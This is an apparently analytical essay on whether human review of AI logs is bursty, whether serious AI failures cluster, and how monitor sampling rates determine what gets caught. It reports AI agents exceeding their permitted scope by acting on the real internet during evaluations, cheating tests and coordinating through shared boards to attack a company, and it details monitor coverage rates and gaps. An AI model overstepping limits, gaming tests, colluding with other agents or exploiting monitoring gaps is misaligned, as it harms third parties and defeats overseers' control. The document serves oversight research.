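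With all developers included, the individual average was only 0.12. The researchers attribute this to occasional contributors being less bursty, but short records probably account for some of it. For example, a developer with three commits can't have a B above zero.

Projects were burstier than the people in them. If developers worked independently, one person's commits would often fall in another's pauses, and the combined stream would look more like a Poisson process. But developers share release dates and holidays, and they respond to each other. Qarkaxhija and colleagues found more chains of unusually quick responses than in shuffled data in 28 of the 51 projects, though the number of projects ranged from 12 to 42 depending on their definitions. If reviewers also stop and start together, hiring more of them will fill fewer of the pauses than it would if they worked independently.

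### Waiting for a code review

Many software projects require a second programmer to review each change. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analysed 350,043 such reviews. The table gives the hours between a change's submission and the first response from someone other than its author. The CVs are calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

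| Project | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice | 15.8 | 60 | 154 | 2.6 |
| Eclipse | 16.2 | 126 | 424 | 3.4 |
| GerritHub (many projects) | 2.9 | 43 | 159 | 3.7 |
| OpenStack | 4.3 | 52 | 204 | 3.9 |
| Mozilla | 5.5 | 43 | 183 | 4.2 |
| Blender | 8.4 | 126 | 655 | 5.2 |
| FreeBSD | 4.4 | 102 | 635 | 6.2 |
| LLVM | 5.5 | 84 | 526 | 6.3 |

These waits vary far more than the referees' times. The mean is between about 4 and 23 times the median, compared with 1.44 times for an exponential distribution. The researchers also read the histories of a random sample of reviews whose first response took more than eight hours. Only 2% of the reviewers commented on the delay, and most of those said they had been busy with something else. This is consistent with reviewers working from a priority list, but so few comments are very little evidence.

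FreeBSD and LLVM set no fixed deadline for reviewers, while Mozilla asked for an answer within a week and Blender within three working days. The two projects without deadlines have the highest CVs, but four projects are too few to show that deadlines caused the difference. The records also differ in length. The first four rows cover only 2013 to 2015, so extreme waits are less likely to appear in them.

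Each row pools many reviewers and mixes trivial changes with difficult ones. As with email, pooling can create a heavy tail even if every individual works steadily. So the table shows that some changes wait a very long time, but not that any particular reviewer works in bursts.

### When the programmer is an AI agent

AI agents now submit many code changes as pull requests, which are proposals that wait for someone to merge them into the project or close them. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) uses a dataset of 33,596 pull requests that agents submitted from late 2024 to July 2025. Of the merged pull requests, 57.7% were merged within six minutes. Merged pull requests that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

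Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, measured the time to a decision in the same dataset. For OpenAI's Codex, the median was under an hour and the mean was 19.4 hours. For GitHub's Copilot and for Devin, the medians were 13 and 9 hours, and both means were more than 80 hours. More recent figures for vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, also have long tails, although they cover pull requests from people as well as agents. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports a median of 1.04 days for vLLM, but a tenth of the pull requests took more than 16.8 days. If the times were exponentially distributed with the same median, the slowest tenth would take more than 3.5 days. For SGLang, the median was 0.62 days and the slowest tenth took more than 14.3 days.

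These times all cover the whole process, and often no person took part. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, of the AI agents' pull requests that got any review, AI agents alone reviewed 57.6% and humans alone only 8.1%. AI reviewers typically start within one to five minutes, according to *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). A six-minute merge may therefore involve a human who glanced at the change, an AI reviewer, or no reviewer.

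Russo also found that about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stayed open came from differences between projects, even after allowing for the changes, the agents and the projects' recorded features. Pooling fast and slow projects makes the tail of the overall distribution longer. We could learn more about human reviewers from these datasets if someone extracted the times of human reviews and grouped them by reviewer.

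### Security analysts and moderators

Security analysts' work is closer to reading AI logs. They go through alerts, most of them harmless, and decide which ones need action. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports how long analysts at a university took to close 108 tickets with help from an AI assistant. The median was 11.5 minutes and half the tickets took between 7.3 and 27.9 minutes, but the slowest took about five days. If the times had been exponentially distributed with the same median, the slowest of 108 would typically have taken about an hour and a half.

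These ticket completion times include interruptions, handovers and the time after a shift ended. The researchers say the longest times come from tickets that analysts left open, not from days of work. An analyst can look at an alert promptly at 16:50 and still have a long completion time because they close it the next morning.

Content moderators' activity logs could show whether they work in bursts, but nobody seems to have analysed them for this. For *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) collected private logs of more than 800,000 actions by over 900 volunteer moderators on Reddit. The logs record who did what and when. To estimate working time, the researchers grouped actions into streaks, starting a new one after any gap of more than 60 seconds. They didn't report how long these gaps were.

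Platforms' public records are less useful. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025), a study of moderation decisions that platforms report under EU law, found that Facebook acted on some posts about a month after they appeared. The study gives batch reviews or scheduled automatic moderation as possible reasons, but only the first would be evidence that human reviewers work in bursts.

The best data on gaps between judgments may come from people rating films. *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues, 2014) examined the gaps between each person's actions on several websites, including MovieLens, where users rate films. About 92% of the gaps between ratings belonged to two groups, with typical lengths of 8 and 37 seconds. Another 7% belonged to a group with a typical length of about three days. Wikipedia edits showed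 a similar pattern, with typical gaps of about two minutes within a session and 12 hours between sessions. Pooling people with different average speeds is unlikely to produce such clearly separate groups. But MovieLens users rate films as a hobby, without assigned films or deadlines.

### People who read AI transcripts

No published study appears to have measured the gaps between one person's reviews of AI transcripts, alerts or audit samples. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on human oversight of AI as mostly conceptual work or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. A typical controlled study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), tested how well people find errors in records of an AI agent's actions. With a new display, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but weren't noticeably more accurate. The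 researcher decides when people look in such experiments, so the results can't show how people would space their reviews at work.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure how long staff take to review and fix problems that automatic monitors have flagged. That would be valuable, but it is again a completion time, and it wouldn't reveal long pauses in reviewing material that no monitor had flagged.

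### What should make reviewing more or less bursty?

Shifts leave long but predictable gaps in each person's record. If colleagues cover those gaps, the remaining risk is at handover, when one person has stopped reviewing and the next hasn't started.

**Deadlines** limit how long an item waits, but they can encourage people to leave everything to the last moment. The reviewer who reads 20 transcripts every Friday never misses a weekly deadline. With a daily deadline, the same person might read four each weekday afternoon. The longest gap would fall from almost a week to about three days, and B from 0.62 to 0.35. A shorter deadline for smaller batches therefore helps more than a strict weekly one.

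**Assigned queues** remove the delay of finding a reviewer. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites a study in which code reviews with this problem took 12 days longer on average. Once the items are in a queue, the reviewer's rhythm depends on how full it is. A standard approximation for one reviewer who starts on each item as soon as possible is

c² = u²r² + (1 − u²)a²

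where c is the CV of the gaps between finished reviews, u is the utilisation, r is the CV of reading times and a is the CV of the gaps between arriving items. Suppose alerts arrive in bursts, with a CV of 3, and reading times have a CV of 0.5. At 30% utilisation, c is about 2.9, because the reviewer mostly waits for alerts and works when they come. At 95% it is about 1.05, because there is nearly always another item to read.

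This assumes that reviewers take whatever comes next. If they can choose, the priority-list model suggests that some items will wait a very long time. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that low-severity incidents took much longer to resolve than more serious ones, because staff often left them open. Items in a random audit sample would probably face similar delays, since nothing marks them as urgent and most turn out to be harmless.

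**Voluntary checks** are likely to be the burstiest. If people look at logs whenever they have time, nothing limits how long they go between sessions. The closest comparison is the Wikipedia editors, whose average B was 0.77.

### A study that would settle it

An AI company could test these predictions with records that its review software may already keep. The study would need the shift schedule and, for each item, the time it arrived, the times a reviewer opened and closed it, and a code for the reviewer. Without opening times, as in Reddit's log of finished reviews, a ten-minute pause looks the same as ten minutes of reading.

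The analysis would first remove each reviewer's off-duty hours, then adjust for busy and quiet hours as Jo and colleagues did with phone calls. Researchers could then calculate B and the memory coefficient M for each reviewer. With 200 gaps, someone who followed a Poisson process would usually have a B between −0.07 and 0.07, so a value like the programmers' 0.39 would stand out. M needs more data, because chance alone can produce values from about −0.14 to 0.14 with 200 gaps, and from about −0.06 to 0.06 with 1,000. A reviewer who reads 20 transcripts a day would provide 200 gaps in two weeks, but the study should run for months because a two-week record can't capture a pause of three weeks.

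The real data could be compared with data shuffled in two ways. Shuffling the order of one reviewer's gaps shows what M would be if the order didn't matter. Swapping review times among people on the same shift shows how bursty each person would look if they only followed the team's rhythm. The second shuffle is stricter than the one in the open-source study, which could move a commit by several years.

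The researchers also need the arrival times. A reviewer who does nothing from 10:00 to 13:00 may have ignored a full queue or had nothing to review, and B is the same in both cases. The researchers should repeat the calculation using only the time when there was something to review. If most of the burstiness disappears, it came from the timing of the alerts and not from the reviewer.

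## Do serious events in AI logs come in clusters?

Companies publish details of few serious events in their logs, but researchers have analysed billions of ordinary requests to language models. Those requests often arrive in bursts. This is a reason to suspect that failures do too, but it is a weaker reason than it seems.

### Bursts in ordinary traffic

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud service over four months. For three general-purpose models, the gaps between requests had a coefficient of variation (CV) above 1, meaning that traffic was bursty, even within a 20-minute window, which is too short for nights and weekends to matter. Traffic to the largest model was bursty on Monday and Tuesday but steady by Thursday.

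Traffic to a role-playing model wasn't bursty at any point in the day the researchers analysed. They think this is because people type the messages to role-play chatbots, whereas programs probably send many of the general-purpose requests in batches. Even if each person chats in bursts, the combined traffic from thousands of independent users evens out, because some are active while others pause. But when a single program sends a large share of the traffic, its bursts show up in the total. For the smallest general-purpose model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests, and a burst on Tuesday night coincided with a peak from one of them.

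*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models on another platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Most models had a CV above 1, regardless of popularity. Many of the bursty ones also had a positive memory coefficient M, so busy and quiet periods both tended to last. About half of users' repeat requests to the same model came within a tenth of a second of the previous one, so programs probably sent much of this traffic.

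Separate accounts can also become busy together. Nixon and colleagues describe a popular model that had little traffic early in one month, until many accounts started using it at about the same time. They suggest the accounts may have been related, perhaps splitting requests between them to stay under the platform's limits.

A third study, *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.48 billion requests over four months. Its CVs describe the number of requests per second, so they aren't comparable with CVs of the gaps between requests. It also reports that the busiest 5% of seconds contained between about 9.5% and 18% of an hour's requests, depending on the type of model and the hour. Without the request rates, these percentages are weak evidence of burstiness, because a Poisson stream can produce similar ones by chance. The busiest 5% of seconds in such a stream would contain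 9.6% of the requests at a rate of six per second, and about 17% at one per second.

### Why bursts of requests may not produce bursts of failures

Suppose every request has the same small chance p of causing a serious failure, whatever happens to the other requests. Busy hours will have more failures on average. But if F is the hourly Fano factor of the requests, the hourly Fano factor of the failures is only 1 + p(F − 1). For rare failures this is close to

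1 + μc²

where μ is the average number of failures per hour and c is the standard deviation of hourly requests divided by their mean.

A month with 100 serious events in 720 hours averages 0.14 an hour (μ). Even if traffic is so uneven that c is 1, the Fano factor of the events is only 1.14, compared with almost 100 in the month where all 100 events fell within one hour. It is low because events are so rare that most bursts of traffic end without causing any. If the same traffic caused 20 events an hour, the Fano factor would be 21.

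Uneven traffic alone can't explain a tight cluster of rare failures. The chance of failure per request has to rise too, at least for some requests. A team can check this by dividing failures by requests. If an hour has ten times the usual number of both, the system is busier but no less reliable. If failures rise tenfold while traffic stays the same, the failures probably share a cause.

### What ties failures together

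**A faulty prompt or environment** can produce the same failure many times. Environments are simulated tasks, with a way of scoring the result, that AI companies use to train and test agents. For example, agents given an impossible task often look for ways around it, and developers run some evaluations thousands of times. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a month-long review flagged over 10% of the environments the company was using in training, for problems that included broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. The company found that such faults contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour.

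Suppose a company runs 1,000 environments 500 times each, and ten of them have a fault that makes agents misbehave in 5% of runs. About 250 runs will fail, all in 1% of the environments. But if the company runs everything in random order over a month, the failures will be spread evenly over the month. A graph of failures per hour would look like a Poisson process, while a list sorted by environment would immediately show that the failures are clustered.

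A single run can contain many failures, because an agent's later actions depend on its earlier ones. An agent stuck in a loop may repeat a bad command until someone stops it. A mistaken belief can also lead to repeated failures. Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, and it suspects that they interpreted later signs of the real internet as consistent with a simulation.

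A new model version can change the chance of failure for every user on the same day. While training its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that didn't mention one, a habit that had spread from tasks that did. The company went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environments. If it had released the model with this habit, examples would probably have appeared in unrelated conversations for as long as the version was in use, forming a cluster by version but not a burst.

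One person or organisation may also cause many events, and one agent's failure can make others more likely, as in a Hawkes process. Incidents in July 2026 show several of these causes at once.

### The AI Security Institute's July evaluation

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes agents that were supposed to solve a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, they took unauthorised actions on the real internet, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July and found no evidence of real-world harm.

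The opening of AISI's account describes a single challenge run 122 times, but the fuller description is of seven models tested on two simulated networks. The technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, also refers to two challenges.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
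| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The actions clustered by run. If 19 actions fell at random among 122 runs, they would affect about 18 runs on average, and the chance that they would affect ten or fewer is about 1 in 18 million. The Fano factor per run is between 1.8 and 4.7, depending on how the 17 Mythos 5 actions were divided among its nine runs. It is probably nearer the top of that range, because AISI says the cases came mainly from one agent's sustained activity.

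The odds make this result look more impressive than it is, because nobody would expect an agent's actions within a run to be independent. The count of 19 also depends on how AISI's analysts divided continuous activity into separate actions, so the number of affected runs is more reliable.

The affected runs also clustered by model. If all the models had been equally likely to misbehave, the chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten runs would be about 1 in 3,000. Mythos 5 was singled out as the worst of seven models after the results were known, but correcting for that still leaves the chance below 1 in 400.

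But that calculation assumes the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. Some of the ten runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one did.

The dates are much weaker evidence of clustering. OpenAI reports that the evaluation started on 25 July, and AISI stopped all the runs on 28 July, within an hour of its security alert. The actions fall within four days because the evaluation lasted four days, and they may have been spread evenly across it. They would still look like a cluster in a year of AISI's logs, because the evaluation combined a hard task, open internet access and disabled misuse filters.

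AISI also found that some prompts were misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. This kind of fault repeats across runs. But it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions.

These figures are more reliable than most because AISI checked all the runs, using automated scans and expert reading. It started only after its security team noticed unusual data transfers. If the team hadn't noticed them, the number of known failures would have depended on which runs someone happened to read.

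### Agents that influence each other

Earlier the same month, agents in an OpenAI evaluation influenced each other on a much larger scale. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a very hard cybersecurity test to work on independently. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

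Greenblatt (2026) summarises an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups. Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. Between 7 and 13 July, they used the board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so a log organised by run would list these as hundreds of separate failures. Treating them as independent would badly misrepresent the risk. If 700 failures were independent, a repeat of the evaluation would probably produce about 650 to 750. Because these failures had a common origin, a repeat might produce none or several thousand.

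### Campaigns by one organisation

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of its Claude models that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The largest case by volume involved distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and says the campaign used fake accounts to get around Anthropic's restrictions.

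The campaign's exchanges formed an enormous cluster when grouped by organisation, but they were not very concentrated in time. The 151 million exchanges averaged about 1.6 million a day over the three months, with a peak of just under 3 million. Daily traffic might have stayed high for a long stretch.

It would also have been hard to see by looking at one account at a time. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts were involved, so each averaged fewer than 900 exchanges a day. In another case, Anthropic says that the Chinese AI company Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts, or about 56 requests per account and fewer than six a day. Events like these look like a cluster only once someone works out that the accounts belong together.

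Sometimes an event doesn't look serious until someone finds the related ones. One company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on a network of dating apps. In two weeks, they sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 users, who had been told that the service was fully human. Claude's instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-playing app, and Anthropic says no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money. A careful reviewer who read one of these conversations could reasonably have marked it harmless.

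Account names can also mislead in the other direction. A French advertising company used one Claude account to write for about 70 fake news websites, which looked like independent newsrooms from outside and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. In other cases, attackers used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so grouping by account would have put the attackers' requests in the same cluster as the customers' legitimate ones.

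These cases show that large clusters exist, but not what share of misuse they make up. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. Its investigators also look for accounts connected to those they already know about, which makes them more likely to find clusters than isolated misuse.

### Why incident dates are misleading

Lists of published incidents cover several companies, but clusters in their dates can be hard to interpret. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. Until they do, the dates in any such list will partly reflect when people looked for incidents and when they chose to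 publish them.

OpenAI's disclosure in July, for example, prompted Anthropic to examine its own evaluations, and Anthropic reported its three incidents on 30 July. AISI told OpenAI about its incident on 3 August and published its account the next day. A list sorted by publication date would show a sudden wave of incidents. The events at OpenAI and AISI did happen less than three weeks apart, but Anthropic's incidents came to light at that time because OpenAI's announcement had led it to search. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which could add older events to the same wave.

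News coverage probably has a similar effect. After a major incident, journalists are more likely to report a minor one they would have ignored a month earlier, and companies have more reason to disclose it. When attention fades, reports may fall even if the number of incidents doesn't.

Publishing incidents in batches can make them look clustered when they aren't. Suppose a company has 52 incidents at random times in a year and publishes 26 of them in June and 26 in December. The monthly Fano factor will be about 1 if the incidents are counted by event date, but about 22 if they are counted by publication date. Anthropic's September report is an extreme case, with about nine months of activity published at once.

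Incident lists can also hide real clusters. AISI's evaluation could be one, ten or 19 entries, depending on whether the list counts incidents, runs or actions. The attack on Hugging Face is usually described as one incident, though about 700 agents took part. A test for clustering on such a list might detect bunching caused by the publication schedule and miss the hundreds of related failures inside a single entry.

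### Testing a log for clusters

A company could avoid most of these problems by testing its own logs. For each run, it would need the time, account, model version, and prompt or environment, as well as whether the run contained a serious failure. It would also need to keep the runs that went well, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether a prompt with 20 failures fails unusually often or was just used many times.

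One simple test for clustering is to count pairs of failed runs that share a feature, such as a prompt. Suppose there are 100 failures and 1,000 prompts, each used equally often. The failures form 4,950 pairs, and about five of these will share a prompt if failures are independent and every prompt is equally risky. A single faulty prompt with 25 failures would add 300 pairs that share a prompt.

Prompts are rarely used equally often, so the company would shuffle the failures to find how many pairs would share a prompt by chance. It would keep every run's time, account, prompt and version, randomly reassign the 100 failures among the runs, count the pairs of failures that share a prompt, and repeat this a few thousand times. It could do the same for pairs that share an account or fall within the same hour.

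The company could remove the effects of busy periods and new releases by shuffling failures only among runs from the same hour and model version. If the real data still had far more matching pairs than the shuffled data, likely explanations would include faulty prompts, connected accounts and agents that influence each other. But the test can only find connections that the log records. For OpenAI's evaluation, the log would need to show which agents had used the message board.

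## How are AI logs sampled for human review?

In Anthropic's published accounts of how it monitors its own staff's use of Claude, AI monitors read a share of the traffic after the fact, and people read a small part of what the monitors flag. The accounts don't describe a Poisson schedule, in which reviewers would look at the logs at random moments.

### What the monitors read

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes two monitors, both Claude models. The output monitor reads only what the monitored model wrote, including any extended thinking (reasoning the model writes out before it answers). The prompt monitor also reads the model's input. The share of traffic they read depends mostly on whether the traffic comes from a common agent scaffold, which is software that carries out a model's commands and returns the results to it.

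| Internal traffic | Who reads it | Amount read |
|---|---|---|
| Common agent scaffolds: outputs with extended thinking | Output monitor | All |
| Other outputs with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Output monitor | 5% |
| Common agent scaffolds: exchanges in which the agent takes an action | Prompt monitor | 25% |
| Other traffic through the programming interface with signs of tool use | Prompt monitor | 0.2% |
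| All traffic | Prompt monitor | A further 0.02% |
| Anything the output monitor flags | Prompt monitor | All |
| The most concerning cases left after filtering | Researchers | About 50 trajectories a week |

These figures cover most of Anthropic's staff but none of its customers. They hadn't changed by August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's summary of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

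The percentages describe per-item sampling, with each exchange with the model counted as one item. Anthropic doesn't explain how it picks the exchanges. If it picks each one independently, this is what survey statisticians call Poisson sampling, which is different from sampling at random moments in time. Suppose a scaffold produces 1,000 exchanges an hour by day and 10 an hour at night. At 0.2%, the monitor would read, on average, one exchange every half hour during the day and one for every 50 hours of nighttime.

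### Why the monitor sees most of a long transcript

The prompt monitor reads only a quarter of the exchanges in which common agents act, but Anthropic says it covers most of the prompts from those scaffolds because most transcripts are many actions long. A scaffold normally sends the model the whole transcript so far with each new step, so a monitor that reads the prompt at step 40 also reads steps 1 to 39.

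If each step has an independent 25% chance of selection, the monitor misses only the steps after the last one selected. In a long transcript, that is three steps on average. The monitor would read about 95% of a 60-step transcript, 72% of a ten-step one and 49% of a four-step one. The last step has only a 25% chance of selection, whatever the transcript's length, though the output monitor reads it if it includes extended thinking.

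This works only if Anthropic selects individual exchanges rather than whole transcripts. If it selected a quarter of the transcripts, the monitor would miss everything in the other three-quarters. It also works less well when a session is too long for the model to process at once. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then compacts the earlier part, so later prompts no longer contain all of the original text.

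Actual coverage seems to be lower than calculated for long transcripts. ai.rud.is reports that roughly half of the text from agent scaffolds reached the prompt monitor at some point. Short sessions and compaction could both explain the difference. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, longer transcripts improve coverage much less, because the unread stretch at the end would average about 500 steps.

### What people read

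In April, the prompt monitor flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read, and automatic filters then removed 95% of those flags. That would leave about 50 flagged exchanges for every 100,000 read. Another AI step summarises these and picks out the most concerning actions for researchers.

The 50 or so trajectories that people read each week are therefore not a random sample, and the share of bad ones among them doesn't show how common bad behaviour is. Anthropic also doesn't say when in the week researchers read them. They could read ten every weekday or all 50 on Friday afternoon.

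Some human review involves random sampling. Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor training and score automated tests, and its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check that these models weren't helping the model under test hide problems. They chose a "substantial minority" of the transcripts through random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on an AI's scores. Anthropic doesn't describe this check as one it runs on a regular schedule.

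People also come across bad behaviour without reading logs. Anthropic's staff review code before it enters shared codebases, and users complain about strange answers. The timing of these reviews and complaints depends on when someone finishes a piece of work or notices a problem.

### Evaluations and one-off searches

The April system didn't cover most evaluations or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Anthropic used separate monitors for training. It wrote on 31 August that it had generally run automated reviews on a sample of evaluation transcripts afterward, and had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time.

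By then it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its frontier models, but it gave no new sampling rates. It had also added a classifier to its internal cybersecurity evaluations. If a model tries to break out of the test environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so the attempt itself prompts human review.

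Anthropic has also searched old logs without sampling them. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, such as public web addresses. The scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those, a task that would have taken people about 3,500 years at 50 transcripts a week.

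Searching a whole set of logs avoids the risk that a random sample will miss an event, but the search still covers only the logs someone thought to include. Anthropic's earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts left out a set that also turned out to have had internet access, and reading a larger share of the 141,000 wouldn't have uncovered any events in that set.

### What EU law requires

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically (Article 12) and to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively (Article 14). Providers must also collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime (Article 72). The Act doesn't set a sampling rate, and these three articles don't specify how often a person must read the logs.

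Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system should understand what it can and can't do. But Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that the Act doesn't specify well how much those people must understand.

### Would a model misbehave more than once?

A low sampling rate matters less if a model that misbehaves does so repeatedly, because monitors then get several chances to notice. Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview, the model its April update assesses, would probably attack more than once if it attacked at all. An attack here means an attempt at one of the harmful actions the update considers, such as planting a backdoor in code.

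Suppose the model has n good opportunities and attacks at each one independently with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is np(1 − p)^(n−1). It is highest when p = 1/n, where it equals (1 − 1/n)^(n−1). That is 44% for three opportunities, and it falls towards 37% as n grows. So even at the rate most likely to produce a single attack, the model will more probably attack either never or at least twice. (Anthropic's footnote gives the right percentages for this, but its formula leaves out a "1 −".)

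However, this doesn't show that a model which attacks once will probably attack again. If a model has 100 opportunities and a 1% chance of attacking at each, the probability is 37% that it never attacks, 37% that it attacks once and 26% that it attacks more than once. If it attacks at all, it is therefore more likely to attack once than repeatedly. With many opportunities, repeated attacks become more likely than a single attack only when the expected number of attacks is above about 1.26. The chance that a model which attacks at all will do so more than once is 84% when the expected number is three, and 5% when it is 0.1.

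The calculation also assumes that p is the same at every opportunity. If a model attacks 90% of the time in one unusual situation and never otherwise, and that situation comes up once, the chance of exactly one attack is 90%. The calculation further assumes that one attack doesn't prevent the next. Anthropic makes an exception for attacks that change the model's weights or prompts in a way that makes later attacks less likely.

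A shared cause, such as a faulty prompt, is less of a threat to this part of the argument, because it makes several attacks more likely once there has been one. It is more of a problem for the next step, where the monitors have to catch at least one attack. If ten attacks all come through a scaffold that the monitors don't cover, the monitors will miss all ten. The argument therefore needs some independence between where the attacks happen and what the monitors read.

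Anthropic's August report makes that step explicit. It argues that a model would probably make several attempts, that many would fall in monitored traffic, that the monitors would probably detect at least one, and that staff would then probably limit the harm. It applies this reasoning only to reversible harm.

Anthropic also expects that someone would notice if a complicated plan spread to hundreds of copies of a model over a few days, because the copies would have to communicate through text that monitors or staff can read. That would help keep the copies' decisions independent. However, agents did pass instructions to each other in the July evaluations at OpenAI and AISI, which is a reason for doubt, although neither took place inside Anthropic's monitored systems.

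### How many audits are enough?

In October, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which would test people instead of logs. Independent auditors would choose a piece of an AI company's research or code and question the staff responsible for it, who couldn't use AI to answer. If the staff didn't understand the work well enough, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. The chance of finding a failure is calculated the same way as when someone reads randomly chosen transcripts. This table gives the number of audits needed for a 50%, 90% or 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

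| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a share f of the work would fail an audit, n audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. For 17 audits and a 25% failure rate, the probability is 99.2%. Bodkin and colleagues describe 17 audits a quarter as a modest budget.

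They assume that the auditors choose at random, without looking for warning signs, and that failures are independent. The second assumption is stricter than necessary. Suppose 20 teams have produced 20 pieces of work each, and five teams understand none of theirs. The failures are completely clustered by team, but 17 pieces drawn at random from all 400 would still include a failure more than 99% of the time. If the auditors instead picked one team at random and audited 17 of its pieces, they would have a 75% chance of finding no failures. Spreading the 17 audits over four random teams would lower that chance to 28%.

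So the auditors need to draw each piece separately from the full list. The 25% failure rate also has to hold for that list. If the rate is an average over several years, with most failures in a few bad months, the table doesn't give the chance of finding a failure in an ordinary quarter.

Random selection may be harder to guarantee. The proposal gives auditors a lot of discretion and calls for only some audits to be random, or spread across the organisation by stratified sampling. If five of the 17 audits were random, those five would have a 76% chance of finding a failure. The other 12 might do better or worse than random audits, depending on how good the auditors' suspicions were. Auditors can drop an audit they chose themselves if the work looks well understood, but they must go ahead with the random ones, which is a useful protection.

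The table's figures also depend on auditors recognising every failure they review. If they recognised four in five, 17 audits would give a 97.7% chance of finding at least one failure, and a 99% chance would take 21 audits.

Bodkin and colleagues say that warning signs become important for early detection when failures are less common. In AI logs, serious failures may be far rarer than 5%. If one trajectory in 10,000 contained a serious failure, reviewers would need to read about 46,000 randomly chosen trajectories to have a 99% chance of finding at least one. At 50 a week, that would take nearly 18 years, which is a good reason to use monitors to select most of what people read.

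## Does random sampling miss clustered events?

A team can miss a cluster because none of it is in the sample, even if the team follows its sampling plan exactly and its reviewers recognise every serious event they read. How likely this is depends mainly on whether the team randomly picks log entries, stretches of time, whole sessions or single moments.

### Picking single entries

In per-item sampling at a rate of p, the team skips any one event with probability 1 − p, so it skips all k events in a cluster with probability (1 − p)^k. This probability doesn't depend on when the events happen, so the team is just as likely to miss all of 100 events in one hour as all of 100 events spread over a month.

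The sampling rate and the number of events matter much more. The AI Security Institute's July evaluation recorded 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs. If each action were a separate log entry and the log were sampled at 0.2%, one of Anthropic's rates, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.998^19, or 3.7%. If each run were a single entry and the rate were 25%, another of Anthropic's rates, the chance would be 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. For a 95% chance of catching at least one event, a cluster has to contain about 1,500 events at 0.2%, 59 at 5%, or 11 at 25%.

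One event can be visible in many log entries, because each entry usually includes the whole transcript so far. An event at step 10 of a 60-step transcript is visible in 51 entries, so a 0.2% sample has a 9.7% chance of revealing it. In the formula, k should be the number of entries that would reveal the cluster.

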